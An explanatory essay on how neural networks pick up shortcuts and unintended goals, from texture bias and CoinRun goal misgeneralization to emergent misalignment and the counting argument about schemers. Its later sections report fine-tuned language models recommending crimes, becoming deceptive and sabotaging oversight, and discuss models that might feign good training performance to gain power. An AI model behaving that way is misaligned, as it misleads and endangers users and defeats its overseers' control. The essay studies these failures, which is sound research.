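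Studying a network's internals gives the strongest evidence about how it produces its outputs, because researchers can delete or replace the supposed procedure and see how the outputs change. So far, this has fully succeeded only with small networks on tasks with simple mathematics. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) extends the finding to a network that generates images, but the task is again modular addition.

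All three methods also start from a candidate that people supply, whether a law of force, the contents of a board or a trigonometric identity. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this about probing, and Vafa and colleagues about their own test. So the clearest results concern orbits, board games and sums, where people could already write down the rule. Nobody has a complete rule for recognising a face or judging a page of prose, so a network could follow a compact one that none of these tests would detect.

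## When the target is met but the wrong skill is learned

A network can learn a procedure that is compact but wrong. Most photographs of water birds have water in the background, so a network can label nearly all of them correctly from the background alone. A network that does this will mislabel a duck on a lawn. Researchers call the background a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the designers meant the network to learn.

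Shortcuts come from the same tendency towards simple functions that helps networks avoid memorising their training data.

### A cue that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a network must sort photographs into water birds and land birds, with equal numbers of each. In 95% of the training photographs, the background, water or land, matches the bird. The bird's feet, beak and feathers always give the right answer, but a rule that uses them might take 2,000 bits to write down, while a rule that uses the background might take only 50.

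Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict which rule a network will learn. They add the bits needed for the rule to the bits needed for the labels once the rule is known:

total = bits for the rule + *N* × average bits per label

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and a label given probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, as before. The bird rule can give every correct label a probability of 1, so its labels take no bits. The background rule does best by giving the matching label a probability of 0.95. The correct label then takes 0.07 bits for a photograph that fits the pattern and 4.32 bits for an exception, an average of 0.286 bits per label.

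| Training photographs | Total for the background rule | Total for the bird rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 336 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 5,000 | 1,482 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 2,914 bits | 2,000 bits |

The bird rule becomes the shorter description at about 6,800 photographs. With fewer than 70, listing the labels at one bit each is shorter than using either rule.

A more reliable shortcut takes more data to replace. If the background matched the bird in 99% of the photographs, it would take about 24,000 of them for the bird rule to replace the shortcut. If it always matched, no amount of data would be enough. Pretraining reduces the amount of data needed, as Marty and colleagues point out. If the bird rule takes only 400 bits to describe as a change to a pretrained network, it replaces the shortcut after about 1,200 photographs.

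### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested whether networks switch rules when this calculation predicts, because gradient descent does not itself count bits. Their networks decided whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The correct answer could always be determined from the digit's shape, while its colour indicated the correct answer 75% of the time.

To estimate how complex a feature is to learn, the researchers scrambled the other features and trained networks on more and more examples. They added up the extra loss a network had before it fully learned the feature, so a feature that networks learn quickly counts as simple. They then trained new networks on the ordinary images. To see which feature each network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained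 on many relied on shape.

In another version, more data made the networks less reliable. The images came from two groups. Red meant a high digit in one group and a low digit in the other, so colour alone was useless. A pattern of 32 pixels along the right edge identified the group, but each group had 50 different patterns. The researchers also made 15% of the labels disagree with the digit's shape, so shape was right 85% of the time, while colour and pattern together were always right. The networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate number of images, but with more images they memorised the patterns, which would not help with images from a new group.

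Across all the settings tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the theory, but only for small fully connected networks on an artificial task where the features were easy to separate. Applying the theory also requires training networks on each feature separately to measure how hard it is to learn. An engineer could therefore use it to predict which of two known features a network will learn, but not to find which features of a new dataset will be easy to learn.

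In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) found that in larger networks, too, the best strength of simplicity bias varies with the task. They worked with CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions. In one model, they replaced ReLU with a smoother function, which made the network less sensitive to fine detail, and fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.3% on a newer collection of similar photographs, but fell from 41.2% to 26.6% on images altered slightly to mislead the network. The best amount of smoothing was lower for wildlife-camera photographs than for CIFAR-10, probably because fine detail matters more in them.

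### Texture and shape

Most people can recognize a cat drawn only in outline. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether image networks also rely on shape. They used 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and counted how often people and networks chose the shape's category and how often they chose the texture's.

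People went by shape in 95.9% of these decisions. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet did so in only 17% to 43%, with the widely used ResNet-50 at 22%. All four networks had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so the difference did not show up on ordinary images. Many of the mixed images were hard for both people and networks, and the percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

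Texture was enough to meet most of the target. Geirhos and colleagues also used a modified ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an animal's outline. It still put the right category, out of 1,000, among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for the ordinary network. Training on ImageNet therefore does little to make a network learn whole shapes.

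Later networks rely more on shape. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights relied on shape in up to 87% of such decisions. This fits the description-length account, since the network had trained on billions of images, but its size and architecture also differed. Data augmentation matters too. Katherine Hermann and colleagues found in 2020 that random cropping made networks rely more on texture, while distorting colours and adding blur or noise made them rely more on shape.

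### Equal test scores, different networks

Two networks can learn different skills even if their training differs only in the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. As the two-weight model showed, when more than one solution fits the training data, the starting weights can determine which one the network learns.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed in 2020 that this happens in practice. They trained many copies of an image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies had almost the same accuracy on the usual test photographs but differed much more on stress tests, which deliberately change the conditions, for example by pixelating the photographs. Networks trained to detect eye disease in retinal images also had similar overall scores but differed on images from a type of camera that was missing from the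 training data.

D'Amour's group called this underspecification, because the training data and the usual test on held-out images from the same source do not specify which of these networks the engineers want. If an engineer picks the network with the best test score, how well it works on images from the unfamiliar camera is more or less a matter of chance.

### An agent that runs past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a system can keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

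When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so it had kept its ability to play. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level, and was apparently easier to learn. The reward was correct in this case, whereas the over-optimised reward models described earlier gave wrong scores.

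An agent that ignores the coin will often collect it by accident, so the size of the effect is easy to misjudge. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which an ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Even this small difference may come from the ordinary agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it generalized by colour rather than shape. A third earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It had trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every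 key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn partly because it gave the agent more frequent feedback.

"Goal" here describes behaviour, and the coin-running agent need not have stored a goal. One part of the agent chose moves and another estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept moving right all 114 times, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

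### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Language models can generalize too widely. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training requests were for insecure code to use in a security course.

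OpenAI's researchers reproduced emergent misalignment by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

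The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Betley's group found bad answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a set of 48. The effect also doesn't always appear. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but did not show the broad effect. Training on texts written by people produced the broad effect only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned.

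### Is the broad solution easier to learn?

Description length may explain why a model might learn more than the examples require. Suppose a pretrained model has an internal feature for harmful advice, and that strengthening this feature everywhere takes 20 bits to describe. Strengthening it only for questions about code takes another 30 bits to specify the condition. If every training example is about code, both changes fit equally well, so more such examples cannot offset the extra 30 bits. Similarly, "go right" was simpler to describe than "go to the coin", and both rules fit the training levels because the coin never moved.

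Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) supported this argument with measurements. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) both report that Soligo's group found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, judging by efficiency and stability. Efficiency is roughly how much a given change to the weights lowers the loss, and stability is how well the solution survives small disturbances to the weights. Zhang and Weckauff's group looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice. No run clearly improved behaviour on other subjects without a higher training loss. They changed only the schedule, so other methods might still find a narrower solution.

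Several groups have looked for the feature that such training strengthens. Wang and colleagues separated GPT-4o's internal values into 2.1 million features and found one, which they named "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original model caused misbehaviour, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misbehaviour. They also produced broad misbehaviour by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. They suggest that the model already had a representation of general misbehaviour, which training drew on, because a reward carries so little information.

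*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features in four openly available models back to text. The closest matches among a million web documents were stories about villains, domination and deliberate harm, so the models' prior may have come partly from fiction.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the representation exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a model with 14 billion weights the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how the model's internal values differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing them throughout later training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size had no effect. Adding them to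 the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This shows that the broad behaviour depends on something already in the model. It is weaker evidence that a narrow alternative was available, because removing the differences also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Nadaf's results also did not match an important part of the original finding. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code presented as teaching material.

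A rival explanation is that any narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues for this based on changes inside models trained on insecure code. Zhang and Weckauff's group found some support for it by fine-tuning models on answers from a chemistry forum. Even the highest-rated answers led to some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated ones led to more. But the loss of safety training can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues saw just as strong an effect after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

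*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause as still contested, because each explanation rests on a different mixture of models, data and training methods. The evidence for a pre-existing representation is good. Soligo's result plausibly explains why training uses that representation broadly, but the result needs testing on more models and more realistic data.

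### Counting possible goals

These experiments bear on a larger dispute about the goals that training might give to much more capable systems. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered schemers, models that perform well in training because this helps them gain power later. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models capable of it. Part of his case is a counting argument, which runs roughly as follows:

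1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward.
2. A schemer can earn a high reward with almost any long-term goal, because good performance in training helps it reach that goal later.
3. More of the possible models that earn a high reward are therefore schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of the counting argument. He argues that if so many goals lead to scheming, then scheming deserves substantial probability until somebody gives a reason training would avoid it.

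Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly object to inferring that training will probably produce a certain kind of function because there are more functions of that kind. By the same reasoning, training should produce networks that fail on new inputs, since far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new inputs than generalize. Trained networks generalize anyway, so counting functions is a bad way to predict what training produces.

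The reply is right about the plain count, because the experiments with random weights showed that networks are enormously more likely to compute some functions than others. But it doesn't show that networks learn the intended goal. The coin-running agent generalized well to new levels as long as the coin stayed at the end, and nobody could have detected its wrong goal on those levels. Success on held-out data is evidence against memorising, but not against a goal that earns the same reward in every test.

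Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that the argument should give shorter programs more weight, much as Solomonoff induction does. Memorising then becomes unlikely because it needs a long program, but scheming may not need one. The result depends heavily on the exact lengths. Suppose a million long-term goals would lead to scheming, and each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability. If each of the million takes 10 more bits to describe than the intended goal, together they are about 1,000 times as likely as the intended goal. If each takes 30 more bits, the intended goal is about 1,000 times as likely as all of them combined. Nobody knows the real number of bits, or whether halving is the right rule for trained networks.

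The claim that a schemer could have almost any goal is based on the idea that a goal is a separate component that could hold any content. Belrose and Pope also reject this idea, because they think a network's goals are just patterns in its behaviour. Two parts of the coin-running agent had learned different substitutes for the coin, which fits their view better than the idea of a single stored goal. But that agent was small and did no long-term planning, so it provides little evidence about a system that does. Carlsmith's claim also depends on further assumptions, including that the model understands its own training and that performing well would actually protect its goal from being changed.

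Langosco and colleagues' experiments seem to weaken the claim that non-schemers need specific goals, because going right, reaching the wall and getting the coin all earned full reward in training. Carlsmith counts agents that learn a substitute goal as non-schemers whose goals have misgeneralized. He can reply that their goals must still lead to reward in each training level, while a schemer's need not. But in every one of these experiments, the agent learned a substitute closely tied to the reward, so the results support the worry that training produces unintended goals much better than the prediction that it produces schemers.

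### Which remedies work

A shortcut that never fails in training can survive any amount of data, so the obvious remedy is to include cases where it fails. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The shortcut was harder to remove in the maze, where the agent kept relying on location until Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese around within quite a large area of the top right corner.

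More examples of the same kind cannot replace varied ones. In Marty and colleagues' experiment with edge patterns, extra examples of the same kind made the networks rely less on the digit's shape.

Engineers can also break a correlation throughout the training data. Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left shapes roughly intact but made texture useless for identifying the category. When shape and texture indicated different categories, a ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. It was also more accurate on most kinds of distorted images, though not on blurred ones. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, because texture is a useful cue there. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones raised that accuracy to 76.7%.

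This requires knowing which correlation to break. The agent described in *CoinRun* partly avoided this problem by continuing to learn, without reward, in levels where the coin had moved. It learned to go back for the coin where an ordinary agent got stuck. Its designers still had to supply levels in which the two goals required different actions.

A common suggestion for language models is to add harmless data. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to undo the broad effects of training on insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) urge caution about such quick repairs in *An Emergent Mirage*. In their experiments, about 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to repair a model, which then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, much of the apparent rapid repair disappeared,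 and further bad training worked again. They studied a different, smaller model, so this doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' result, but it shows that a repair, like a shortcut, can depend on a superficial feature of the data.

Tests under changed conditions can show which of several networks to reject, though they don't repair a network. Domingues and colleagues built such a test for fine-tuned language models from 3,202 questions on eight kinds of misbehaviour. They leave out questions on the subject of the training data and compare each model with its state before fine-tuning. In nearly all cases, they also compare it with a control trained on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misbehaviour, so the questions were not causing it. Models with the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways, which a single score would not have shown.

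A stress test reveals only the failures somebody thought to look for. Looking inside the network may help a little. In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the "toxic persona" feature became more active before the model's answers showed any misbehaviour. But they had found that feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned.
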